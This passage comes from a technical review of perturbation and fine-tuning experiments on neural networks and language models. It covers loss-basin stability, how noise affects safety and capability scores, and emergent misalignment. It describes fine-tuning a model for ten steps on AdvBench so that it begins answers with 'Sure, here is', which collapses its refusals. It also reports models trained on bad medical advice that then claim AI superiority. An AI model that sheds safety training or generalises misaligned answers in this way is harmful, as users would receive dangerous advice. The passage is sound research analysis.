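Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, ran similar experiments on ResNet-20 and found that the barrier vanished if they made the copies after the first two or three epochs. But their results on disagreement differ from those of Frankle and colleagues. The distance they measured between the two networks' predictions fell as they made the copies later, and it kept falling after the barrier had gone. This distance is the disagreement rate divided by the rate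 expected if the two networks made independent mistakes. For example, two ten-class classifiers that are each wrong on 10 percent of images would disagree on about 18.9 percent if their mistakes were independent, so an actual disagreement of 9.4 percent gives a distance of 0.5.

It isn't clear why the two groups got different results. Fort and colleagues trained some of their networks at a constant learning rate but also saw the distance fall under a standard schedule. Both groups found that networks with no barrier between them can still give noticeably different answers, so some disagreement between a perturbed network and its twin is normal.

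### One perturbation and identical training noise

In a spawning experiment, the copies receive different noise at every remaining step, so the experimenter can't choose the size of the disturbance or confine it to one moment. Kwok and colleagues made both possible by perturbing one of the two copies once and then giving both the same training noise. They confirmed that without the perturbation, the two copies end up exactly identical. The network can start from random weights or a pre-trained model.

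The perturbation is either Gaussian noise or a batch perturbation, which amounts to one extra training step whose length the experimenter sets. Kwok and colleagues express the size of either perturbation relative to the network's weights at random initialisation.

The main experiments used ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. The learning rate rose over the first 2 percent of training and then fell steadily. The networks reached about 89 percent test accuracy.

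Batch perturbations of 0.01 percent of the initial scale, applied at the start of training, led to large barriers between the two trained copies. When Kwok and colleagues applied perturbations of this scale to fewer and fewer weights, changing one weight out of roughly a million was enough to cause a barrier, even though the change was well below the noise that ordinary hardware introduces.

This sensitivity faded quickly. The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied 0.5 percent of the way through training, after about 125 steps. Halfway through training, only perturbations of 10 percent of the initial scale produced any barrier.

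Kwok and colleagues also scaled a batch perturbation to match the size of the difference that training noise makes in one step. Twins separated by this perturbation had lower barriers between them than twins trained with separate noise for the rest of the run. So although the twins are extremely sensitive at the start of training, a perturbation of that size has no unusual effect even then, compared with ordinary variation between runs.

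Direction made little difference at the start of training, when both kinds of perturbation led to high barriers. Later in training, networks withstood Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations. Gaussian noise moves the weights very little in any particular direction, which may explain both this difference and why Liao and Poggio, who used only Gaussian noise, found no walls after moderate perturbations late in training.

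Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the twins had reached the same solution with their neurons in a different order. Reordering the neurons to bring the weights as close together as possible did not reduce the barriers. They think a better matching method would probably not have reduced them either, since the same kind of matching does reduce barriers between networks with different starting weights. They conclude that the twins had learned different functions.

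Two other measurements support this conclusion. The twins' internal activity, measured by CKA, differed more after earlier and larger perturbations and when the barrier was higher. Averaging the outputs of two twins improved accuracy more when their internal activity was less alike, so at least some of the internal differences affected their answers. Even twins with no barrier between them differed somewhat in their internal activity.

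Raising the learning rate more slowly made networks more stable, as did using a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two helped more, but did not remove the barriers after a perturbation at the start of training. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, made networks less stable.

According to the paper's main text, larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but an appendix reports the reverse for both. This leaves unclear whether the results agree with theory, which predicts that weight decay should pull twins together along flat directions, at least in simple models.

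The twins' separation does not fit simple chaos. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in either the distance between the twins' weights or the barrier, whereas Danovski and colleagues did find exponential growth in their iris network at a high learning rate. The curves for perturbations of different sizes were almost indistinguishable. An exponential phase might have been too short to notice, but Kwok and colleagues leave the cause open.

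### Fine-tuning pre-trained models

Fine-tuning is closer to the situation the hypothesis describes, because the network has already been trained. Kwok and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50 networks on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar photograph dataset with 100 classes, and then fine-tuned each on the other dataset for 20,000 steps. During fine-tuning, they perturbed one of two identical copies of each network.

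Longer pre-training made these networks much more stable. Networks that started from a checkpoint in the first 0.24 percent of pre-training had barriers similar to those of networks trained from scratch. Networks that started from checkpoints at 57 or 191 epochs had barriers of at most 0.01 for every perturbation up to 1 percent of the initial scale. Networks pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and then trained on CIFAR-10 were more stable than those trained in the opposite order.

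But the weights did not return, which counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis. In the networks that went from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.001 percent at the start of fine-tuning left the twins 39.4 apart at the end, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. Training evidently produced nearly all of this distance, and the perturbation only started the divergence. In the networks that went from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the distances were 68.0 and 70.7.

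Larger models gave less consistent results. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned four vision transformers, with 86 million to 632 million weights, on CIFAR-100. As before, earlier and larger perturbations led to higher barriers. The barriers were highest in a model that had received extra training on ImageNet after its main pre-training, where they were about ten times as high as in a model of the same size without this extra stage. Kwok and colleagues count this as evidence that longer pre-training can reduce stability, but the extra stage also changed the training data, so length may not be the cause.

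The language-model experiments compared checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training, each fine-tuned on five language tasks. The checkpoints came from MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models. Perturbations early in fine-tuning again did more damage than later ones, but longer pre-training did not consistently help. The most heavily pre-trained checkpoint had the highest barriers on two tasks, QNLI (judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

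Kwok and colleagues suggest that the longest-trained checkpoint had fitted its pre-training data too closely and become brittle, an effect of overtraining that Springer and colleagues studied in 2025. Their evidence is that this checkpoint was less accurate on the two tasks before fine-tuning. This evidence is weak because QNLI has two possible answers, and the checkpoint's accuracy of 44 percent was close to guessing, as were the earlier checkpoints' 52 and 54 percent. After fine-tuning, the longest-trained checkpoint was the most accurate of the three, with 91 percent on QNLI against 89 and 84 percent. Longer pre-training therefore produced a more accurate fine-tuned model, but also a higher barrier between its twins.

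The RTE result is less informative because none of the fine-tuned models did well. They fit the training set of about 2,500 examples closely but scored between 64 and 66 percent. A barrier on the training data may therefore reflect different ways of memorising the examples more than different ways of doing the task.

The last experiment used OLMo-1B, a text-generating model with about a billion weights. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints trained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Later checkpoints and earlier perturbations led to higher barriers. Here too, more pre-training could make fine-tuning less stable, the opposite of the ResNet-50 result.

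The link between barriers and distance also varied across models. In the ResNet experiments, twins further apart in weight space had higher barriers between them. The fine-tuned BERT models showed little or no link, while OLMo's results were more like the ResNets'. So for some language models, the distance between the twins' weights doesn't even roughly indicate whether they share a loss basin.

### What the twin experiments leave unmeasured

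Kwok and colleagues compare the perturbed network with its unperturbed twin after both have finished training. They don't measure whether the perturbed network returned to its weights from before the perturbation. The unperturbed twin also keeps moving after the copies separate, particularly during fine-tuning on a new task, so the twins can end up in the same loss basin far from the weights they had when the perturbation was applied. The comparison suits a hypothesis about what the network would have become without the perturbation, but it gives no evidence that training preserves what the network was already doing.

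The experiments also show little that strictly counts as return. Kwok and colleagues note that the barrier and the distance between the twins were negligible immediately after the perturbation and grew during training, so in most cases there was no obvious damage to repair. Larger perturbations that visibly damage a trained network would test recovery better. Springer and Kenyon's sign flips come closest to this, but their network had only 25 weights.

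The barrier can also be high without the perturbed network performing worse. Average test accuracy was between 88 and 90 percent across all the ResNet-20 settings, and Kwok and colleagues found no relationship between the barriers and final performance. These networks satisfy the weakest version of the hypothesis, which requires only that the loss recover, even when they are perturbed at the very start of training.

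The stronger interpretations depend on how often the twins give different answers to the same input. Kwok and colleagues measured internal activity and the benefit of averaging two networks' outputs. Both measures point to real differences, but neither shows how often the answers differ. The study also did not use diagnostic inputs.

Finally, Kwok and colleagues did too few runs to estimate a probability of return: they averaged over three for networks trained from scratch and two for fine-tuned models. Even if every run in a condition had ended in the same solution as its twin, the true basin stability could be as low as 0.37 with three runs, or 0.22 with two, at the 95 percent confidence level.

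## Experiments that add noise to language models without retraining

Because retraining is so expensive, researchers who perturb large language models usually add random noise to the weights and test the model without further training. This measures how much noise the model tolerates, but not whether more training would restore the performance it lost. The experiments are still relevant to the hypothesis because they show how much damage training would have to repair, and because some of the researchers draw conclusions about fine-tuning from them.

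In 2024, Peng and colleagues described a "safety basin", the region around a language model's weights outside which the model stops being safe. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, by Huanran Chen, Zeming Wei and colleagues, extends the idea to other abilities and is the main source on capability basins.

### Flat scores, then collapse

Chen and colleagues tested three chat models of about the same size: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight model from Mistral. The benchmarks were MMLU for general knowledge and language, GSM8K for school mathematics, HumanEval for short programming tasks, and AdvBench for refusing harmful requests. To perturb a model, they drew a random number from a standard normal distribution for each weight, multiplied it by the same small noise scale, and added the result to the weight. At a noise scale of 0.001, a typical weight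 moves by about 0.001.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at exactly 1 up to a noise scale of 0.001. The mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general score at 0.76 up to 0.0015. The coding score was roughly stable at low noise scales but fell to zero at higher ones.

| Noise scale | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0 |

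The coding score stayed constant only near the centre of the basin, although Chen and colleagues write that scores inside a basin "remain literally unchanged". The score had fallen from 88 to 74 by a noise scale of 0.004, and to zero by 0.006.

Larger models have wider flat regions. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion weights, has no clear flat region, and its scores fall smoothly as noise increases. The 7-billion-weight model has an obvious flat region, and the 32-billion-weight model's is nearly twice as wide.

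The width of the region also depends on the ability. In Llama and Qwen, the safety region is as wide as the one for general language ability, while the coding region is narrower. The Mistral model has a much narrower safety region, so Chen and colleagues expect it to lose its safety training more easily when fine-tuned. In three models that also process images, scores likewise stayed flat and then suddenly collapsed. Their region was widest for reading text in pictures and narrower for interpreting charts and for safety.

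Chen and colleagues explain these widths by the order of training. They say pre-training creates a wide basin for basic language ability, and later stages create narrower basins for safety, mathematics and coding. But they tested only chat models that had been through all of these stages, so they could not compare the basins before and after each stage. They also found that easier tasks have wider basins than harder ones, so the coding basin may be narrow because programs are easy to break rather than because the model learned to write them late.

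### Random, fine-tuning and worst-case directions

All of these results concern random directions. Chen and colleagues also used gradient steps to search for the direction that raised the loss most, and scaled it to the same length as the random noise. Every ability in every model collapsed at the smallest step they tried along this direction, so the experiment can't show how small a step would still cause collapse.

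Fine-tuning falls somewhere in between. Chen and colleagues drew a straight line from Qwen2.5-7B through a fine-tuned version of it and measured the scores along the line. They did this for three versions:

- The developer's own long-document version, whose training data they take to resemble the original data. Safety held up about as well as it did along random directions.
- A version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. The flat region was narrower and its edge steeper.
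- A version fine-tuned for only ten steps on AdvBench, so that it learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is". Safety collapsed quickly, but the other abilities stayed intact.

The length of a random noise vector is about the noise scale times the square root of the number of weights. With 7.6 billion weights and a noise scale of 0.003, that is about 260. (Chen and colleagues give 251, which corresponds to 7 billion weights.) The table compares this length with the distances they measured for fine-tuning.

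| Change to the model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Between Qwen2.5-7B's base and chat versions | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its long-document version | 152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a version distilled from DeepSeek | 359 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin. Judged only by how far the weights moved, most of these runs do, though the last one doesn't. But distance is a poor guide when the directions differ so much. Fine-tuning on AdvBench moved the weights the least, yet its direction was the one that destroyed safety.

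The plots also stretch the fine-tuning directions to match the length of the random noise. At a noise scale of 0.003, the step along the Alpaca direction would be about 80 times as long as the weight change in the longer Alpaca run in the table. The shape of the curve that far out is weak evidence of what the fine-tuned model itself has lost.

### The claim about 90 percent of directions

Chen and colleagues plotted only one random direction for each model but report that others looked nearly identical. To support this, they ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B and concluded with 99 percent confidence that, at a noise scale of 0.01, over 90 percent of all directions leave the safety score at its best value.

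This sounds like a great deal to know about a space with billions of dimensions, but such a bound is easy to get. Each random direction is a trial that either passes or fails, just as in an estimate of basin stability. If at least 10 percent of directions were bad, the chance of 44 random ones all passing would be at most

0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097

44 passes in a row are enough for 99 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of directions pass. Chen and colleagues used a two-sided interval, which splits the 1 percent error between an upper and a lower limit and raises the number to 51. They report using 100,000 samples. If all of them had passed, the lower limit would have been above 99.99 percent. A limit close to 90 percent would mean that thousands of the sampled directions failed.

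Random-noise tests can't rule out rare bad directions. Even if 100,000 random perturbations all passed, as many as one direction in 19,000 could still be bad. The gradient search found a worst-case direction that random sampling would almost never hit, and fine-tuning also follows gradients.

The noise scale in this claim is also hard to reconcile with the other results. The same model's coding score falls to zero by a noise scale of 0.006, and Chen and colleagues describe its safety score as constant only up to 0.001. For the smoothing calculation discussed below, their main text gives a noise scale of 0.003 and their appendix gives 0.03. A misplaced factor of ten might explain both mismatches. Until someone repeats the test, the raw scores are a better guide to the width of the region.

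### Does right-or-wrong scoring create the flat region?

The flat scores may come from the way the benchmarks count answers. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, and noise changes these to 0.6 and 0.3. A model that always picks the most likely word still picks the same one, so its benchmark score doesn't change, but its loss on that word rises from 0.36 to 0.51. The score can therefore stay flat while the loss rises, until enough words change to make the answers wrong.

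Chen and colleagues accept much of this. When they scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood instead of by whether its answers were correct, the flat floor disappeared and the curve became smooth. They give the same reason for the gradual decline in performance that Peng and colleagues saw.

Chen and colleagues reply that the flat region can't be due only to words staying the same, because the words do change inside it. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and nine noisy copies of it for a plan to hack into a government database. They always took the most likely word, so any difference came from the weights. All the copies refused, but in different words. One reply was a brief refusal, and another offered advice on cybersecurity instead. They call this semantic stability.

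The example answers the simplest version of the objection, though it is only one prompt. It doesn't remove the threshold, because "refuses" covers many different texts. A safety benchmark is a reasonable measure if we only want to know whether the model refuses. Under stricter readings of the hypothesis, which compare answers input by input, the same example is evidence of change, because the noisy copies no longer gave the same answers as the original even though their safety score was the same.

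### The randomised smoothing bound

Chen and colleagues also use noise to derive a guarantee about fine-tuning. They use randomised smoothing, a method from research on inputs designed to fool image classifiers, but add the noise to the weights instead of the input.

Suppose that noisy copies of the original model, each with fresh noise of scale σ, score p on average. Fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance d. Noisy copies of the fine-tuned model must score on average at least

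Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The result holds for any benchmark with scores between 0 and 1 and for any fine-tuning, including fine-tuning by an attacker.

Their values for the safety of Qwen2.5-7B are σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the guaranteed score falls as follows.

| Distance moved by fine-tuning | Guaranteed score |
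|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.002 | 0.73 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

The guarantee drops to 0.5 after a displacement of about 0.004, although the model tolerates random noise with a length of about 260, nearly 70,000 times as large. The gap arises because the bound must hold for the worst arrangement of good and bad weights that still gives a score of 0.9. In that arrangement, a flat wall divides weight space, with working models on one side and broken ones on the other. If 90 percent of noisy copies work, the wall is 1.28σ, or 0.0038, from the original weights. Fine-tuning that moves the weights straight toward the wall reaches it after that distance, and half of the noisy copies then land on the broken side.

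Random noise can be so much longer because its component along any one direction, including the one that leads to the wall, is only about 0.003.

Real fine-tuning moves the weights much too far for this guarantee to be useful. The shortest run in the table of distances, on AdvBench, moved them by 0.071, which is 18 times the distance at which the guaranteed score falls to 0.5. At 0.071, the guaranteed score is practically zero. To guarantee a score of 0.5 after the longer Alpaca run, the model would have to keep its score of 0.9 under noise about 800 times as large, whereas going from 7 to 32 billion weights only about doubled the width of the basin.

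Chen and colleagues say that the bound is loose and that none of these runs falls within the guaranteed region, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the fine-tuned models kept their abilities. They hope that larger models will fall within the region, since larger models have wider basins and, in the theory of very wide networks, the weights need to move less to learn a new task. They acknowledge that current models are not yet in that regime.

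The guarantee also covers only noisy copies of the fine-tuned model, not the model itself. Chen and colleagues add a theorem that limits how far a single noisy copy can fall below the average. But this theorem requires a limit on how steeply the original score can change with the weights, and a score that counts right and wrong answers has no such limit because it changes in jumps.

### Training with noise to widen the region

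If tolerance to noise protects a model during fine-tuning, it should help to train for that tolerance. Chen and colleagues do this with what they call the GO optimiser, short for "Gaussian-augmented". Each training step adds fresh noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and then applies this gradient to the original weights. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss of the noisy copies instead of the loss at a single point. In the quadratic approximation, noise of scale σ adds

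½σ²(c₁ + c₂ + …)

to the average loss, where the c's are the curvatures in each direction, so the method favours solutions with low total curvature. It does nothing for the flat direction of the sum model, where the curvature is the same everywhere. Noise during training therefore can't protect behaviour that the training data leave unconstrained.

One experiment compared two small GPT-2 models, each with 127 million weights and pre-trained on web text for 300,000 steps. One was trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and the other with GO, which adds noise during training, at a noise scale of 0.01. Both were then fine-tuned on Alpaca with AdamW. The loss on the original web text rose from 2.94 to 3.49 for the AdamW model and from 2.97 to 3.37 for the GO model. Noise during pre-training thus reduced forgetting by about a quarter, although the loss before fine-tuning was slightly higher.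 In a shorter comparison, the GO model learned the Alpaca data almost as fast as the AdamW model.

The differences on benchmarks were smaller. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, accuracy fell by 5.6 points with AdamW and by 4.6 points with GO. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, neither model lost more than half a point.

In a separate set of shorter runs, Chen and colleagues compared GO with two other methods, each at two strengths. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains against the worst nearby weights, and continuous dropout adds noise to the neurons' activity. The table gives the loss on the original web text (lower is better) with the largest weight noise they tested, and after fine-tuning on other data to the longest distance they tested.

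| Pre-training method | With noise of 0.035 | After web text (C4) | After mathematics | After code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| SAM, stronger | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Continuous dropout, weaker | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| Continuous dropout, stronger | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.47 | 7.87 |
| GO | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

GO has the lowest loss in every column, which supports its use. But the table doesn't support the "strict correspondence" that Chen and colleagues see between tolerating noise and resisting forgetting. The model trained with weaker dropout tolerated noise much better than the AdamW model but forgot more on all three datasets. Stronger dropout gave better noise tolerance than SAM but more forgetting after training on mathematics and code.

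Chen and colleagues also argue that random noise sets an upper limit on the harm from benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model and should do less damage than a blind change. Their data suggest the opposite for displacements of the same length. Fine-tuning in this experiment moved the weights only a hundredth as far as the noise did. At the smallest non-zero setting, fine-tuning on C4 still raised the AdamW model's loss from 3.05 to 3.51, whereas noise raised it to 3.07. C4 consists of ordinary web pages, much like the original training text, so this fine-tuning seems to meet their definition of benign, which requires data similar to the original.

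### Does longer pre-training widen the region or shrink it?

Chen and colleagues found that the flat region of their small GPT-2 model widened steadily during pre-training. They suggest that training for longer than the loss alone would justify could make a model more robust to later fine-tuning.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report the opposite. They pre-trained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added Gaussian noise to the finished weights. For noise of a given size, the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) grew steadily with the amount of pre-training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained for longer.

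Springer and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The longer-trained version was better before instruction tuning, but afterward it scored about 3 percent lower on a test of following instructions and 2 percent lower on a set of science questions. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in OLMo-7B, which also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

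The results may conflict partly because the models were trained for different amounts. Chen and colleagues trained on about 160 tokens per weight, eight times the rule of thumb of about 20 that Springer and colleagues cite. Springer and colleagues' 30-million-weight model was trained on between 130 and 4,300. One experiment therefore stops roughly where the other begins, and the region could widen at first and shrink later. The OLMo results are consistent with this, since the smaller model showed problems at about 2,500 tokens per weight, while the larger one had reached only about 430 by the end of its training.

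The choice of measure could also make the same model look more or less robust. Suppose noise raises one model's perplexity from 40 to 44 and a longer-trained model's from 30 to 37. The second model's perplexity rises more, but it is still lower than the first's with noise. Springer and colleagues found this pattern early in training, when extra training improved even the noisy models. Past a certain point, the extra sensitivity outweighed the improvement and the noisy models got worse. This point came earlier with larger noise.

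The experiments also differed in other ways. Springer and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of data and lowered the learning rate to zero each time. Chen and colleagues followed a single run, in which checkpoints can differ in learning rate as well as amount of training. Chen and colleagues also added noise of the same size to every weight, whereas Springer and colleagues scaled it to the spread of the starting weights.

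A simple model shows why sensitivity might grow. Springer and colleagues analyse a network with two linear layers that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s removes s² from the loss. But the network needs larger weights to represent it, and noise then passes through these weights. With layers of width d and noise of scale γ, each new feature changes the loss of the noisy network by about

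(2dγ² − s)s

For d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the first term is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy loss by 3, while one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. From then on, every feature makes the network worse under noise, even though it improves the network without noise. The product model has the same property on a small scale, because its curvature grows with the size of its weights.

Fine-tuning, unlike adding noise, lets researchers use a lower learning rate for a more sensitive model. Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each of their small models and still found that long pre-training eventually increased the damage to the original ability on four of six tasks. Lower rates reduced the damage but left the models worse at the new task. The perturb-and-retrain experiments of Kwok and colleagues on BERT and OLMo also did not clearly favour longer pre-training.

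### Random changes that improve a task

Noise can also raise a model's score. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes, using a noise scale of 0.005, and measured the share of copies that did at least as well as the original. This share rose from 0 percent for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64 percent for the one with 32 billion on GSM8K, and from 8 to 60 percent on Countdown, a puzzle in which one combines given numbers to reach a target.

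If noise only moved the score up or down a little at random, about half of the copies would match or beat the original. The shares for the largest model are not far above half, so on their own they mostly show that the model tolerates noise. Gan and Isola also report that copies that improve by five percent or more become more common as models grow.

They argue that large models are surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists. Across seven tasks, noisy copies that ranked high on one task often ranked low on another, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. A noisy model could therefore score the same on one benchmark even though it had become worse at something else.

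A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that the variety among noisy copies of a model comes from varied training data. They trained a simple network to continue curves and then added noise to its weights. After training on several kinds of curve, the noisy copies continued a given line in many different ways, some of them better than the original. After training on straight lines only, the network was already nearly perfect on lines, and noise couldn't improve it.

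To use the specialists, the researchers draw up to 5,000 noisy copies, keep the 50 that do best on 200 examples, and combine their answers by vote. For a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on GSM8K, much of the gain from voting was superficial. Fixing the format of answers that the original model had already worked out accounted for 19.0 percentage points, and correcting wrong answers accounted for 12.3 points.

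Later work suggests that the specialists are rarer than they first appeared. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on GSM8K with 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models, then tested the best 20 on new questions. In 12 of the models, at least one copy still did better than the original. But on average only a fifth of the selected copies did, so most had probably done well on the first questions by luck. Improvements were more common where a wider region of weights produced the behaviour.

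In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains from selecting and voting, then got similar gains without changing the weights. They added a fixed set of random numbers to each copy's scores for possible next words, so that each copy consistently favored some words over others. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for noise in the weights with the same number of copies. With 5,000 copies, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The gains from voting are therefore no longer good evidence that useful specialists exist near the original weights, though Dufour and colleagues don't rule them out, particularly in models above 7 billion weights, which they didn't test.

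They also measured how closely the effect of noise in the weights resembles a simple shift in the word scores. A linear approximation of this shift correctly predicted 90 percent of the changes in OLMo-3-7B's most likely word at a noise scale of 0.001, 47 percent at 0.004 and 25 percent at 0.006. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score collapsed over roughly the same range of noise scales. This match may be a coincidence, since the two models differ. But it suggests that a model keeps its abilities while the noise only slightly shifts its word scores, and loses them when the noise disrupts the computation that produces those scores.

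## Experiments in which further training restores or removes a behaviour

The noise experiments with language models did not include retraining. Other researchers have kept training after a behaviour appeared to see whether it lasted. In most of their experiments, the disturbance is a change in the training objective, such as new data or the removal of a penalty, rather than a random change to the weights. The researchers measure a behaviour, such as giving bad advice, instead of the loss.

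### Broad and narrow misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a chat model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow field starts giving harmful answers in unrelated fields. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) study why models don't learn only the narrow task. They also describe many of the experiments in a forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

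Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 medical questions with bad answers. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions unrelated to medicine. In a talk on the work, they show typical examples, including claims that AI is superior to people and that women should support men as leaders.

A model trained on bad medical advice mixed with good advice on other subjects still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. Getting rid of the general misalignment required diluting the bad medical advice one to twelve, and at that ratio the model hardly gave bad medical advice either.

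What worked was a penalty on changes outside medicine. It uses the KL divergence, which here compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word. If P stands for one model's probabilities and Q for the other's,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible next words x. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly. If the first model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the second gives each 0.5, it is about 0.19. Soligo and colleagues generated good and bad advice on other subjects and penalised the divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model on this text. Training then minimised

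loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

When the penalty was weaker (a lower λ), some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but scaling up their fine-tuned weights made them do so. These models had learned general misalignment too weakly for the test to detect. The comparisons below therefore use models trained with a stronger penalty, in which scaling had no such effect.

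### Size and tolerance to noise

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in three kinds of fine-tuning, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The simplest trains a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The other two train LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and add the product of two thin matrices to them. The matrices had width 1 in one adapter and width 32 in the other.

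They first multiplied the fine-tuned weights by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical data at each size. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm (the overall size of the fine-tuned weights) to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's. The general solution also changed the model's output more. Its KL divergence from the chat model was about twice the narrow solution's, even on medical questions, where the penalty didn't apply.

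They then added noise according to the formula

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where x stands for the fine-tuned weights, y is a random direction perpendicular to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. If y is as long as x, this turns the weights without changing their length. At ε = 0.5, for example, it turns them by 30 degrees. At every noise level and in all three kinds of fine-tuning, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

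This result is evidence about tolerance to noise, since no training followed the noise. The narrow solution's larger norm may also explain part of the result. If the noise was scaled to each solution's norm, the narrow solution received more noise in absolute terms.

### The reversal test

Soligo and colleagues trained models to reach the narrow solution, then removed the penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. The models became broadly misaligned, whether they were trained with steering vectors or LoRA adapters. A plot of the steering vector's path shows it turning towards the general solution after the penalty is removed.

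In the reverse test, adding the penalty to a model that had already learned the general solution eventually led training to the narrow one.

So neither solution is stable in itself. A model with one number u, for the strength of general misbehaviour, shows how this can happen. Let the loss on the medical data be ½(u − 1)², which is lowest at u = 1, and let the penalty be (k/2)u². Training then settles at

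u = 1 / (1 + k)

from any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. With no penalty, that is 1. With k = 99, it is 0.01. Suppose the model is at 0.01 and someone nudges it. If the penalty is still on, the model always comes back. If the penalty is off, it always leaves for 1, and would have done so without the nudge. The basin stability of the narrow behaviour is 1 in one case and 0 in the other, although the weights are the same. Stability belongs to a behaviour together with an objective, and a claim that a model's good behaviour is stable means little until we know what the model will be trained on next.

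The objective also depends on the amount of data. Soligo and colleagues trained narrow models without any penalty by repeating very few examples many times, about 4 for the smaller adapter and 15 to 25 for the larger. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

Soligo and colleagues find it unsurprising that adding the penalty works, because the penalty pushes the model strongly away from the general solution. They consider the return to general misalignment after the penalty is removed more informative, because removing it lifts a constraint without adding a new push.

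At the narrow solution, the gradients from the medical data and the penalty cancel out. Removing the penalty leaves only the gradient from the medical data, so the weights move unless that gradient is zero. Further training could have fitted the bad medical advice more closely without changing other behaviour, but it brought back general misalignment. Training on the medical data evidently favours the general solution, even though the data contain no general questions. In the sum model, by contrast, the solutions fit the training data equally well, so removing a penalty would leave the weights where they were.

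As with weight decay, comparing a noisy copy only with the unperturbed copy would be misleading here, because without the penalty both would probably become broadly misaligned. The forum post doesn't report the number of repeated runs, so we can't estimate a probability of return from this test.

### Why the general solution fits better

A model that is bad at everything fits bad medical advice better than one that is bad only at medicine, which seems odd. Turner suggests in a comment under the post that the narrow model needs something like an "if medical" condition, and that an imperfect condition raises the loss. The training loss for a word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so one confident mistake can outweigh many small gains.

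If the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.105. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer 0.92 in 99 cases out of 100, but in the remaining case fails to recognise the question as medical and gives the bad answer only 0.01. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.911, but so is its average loss, at 0.129.

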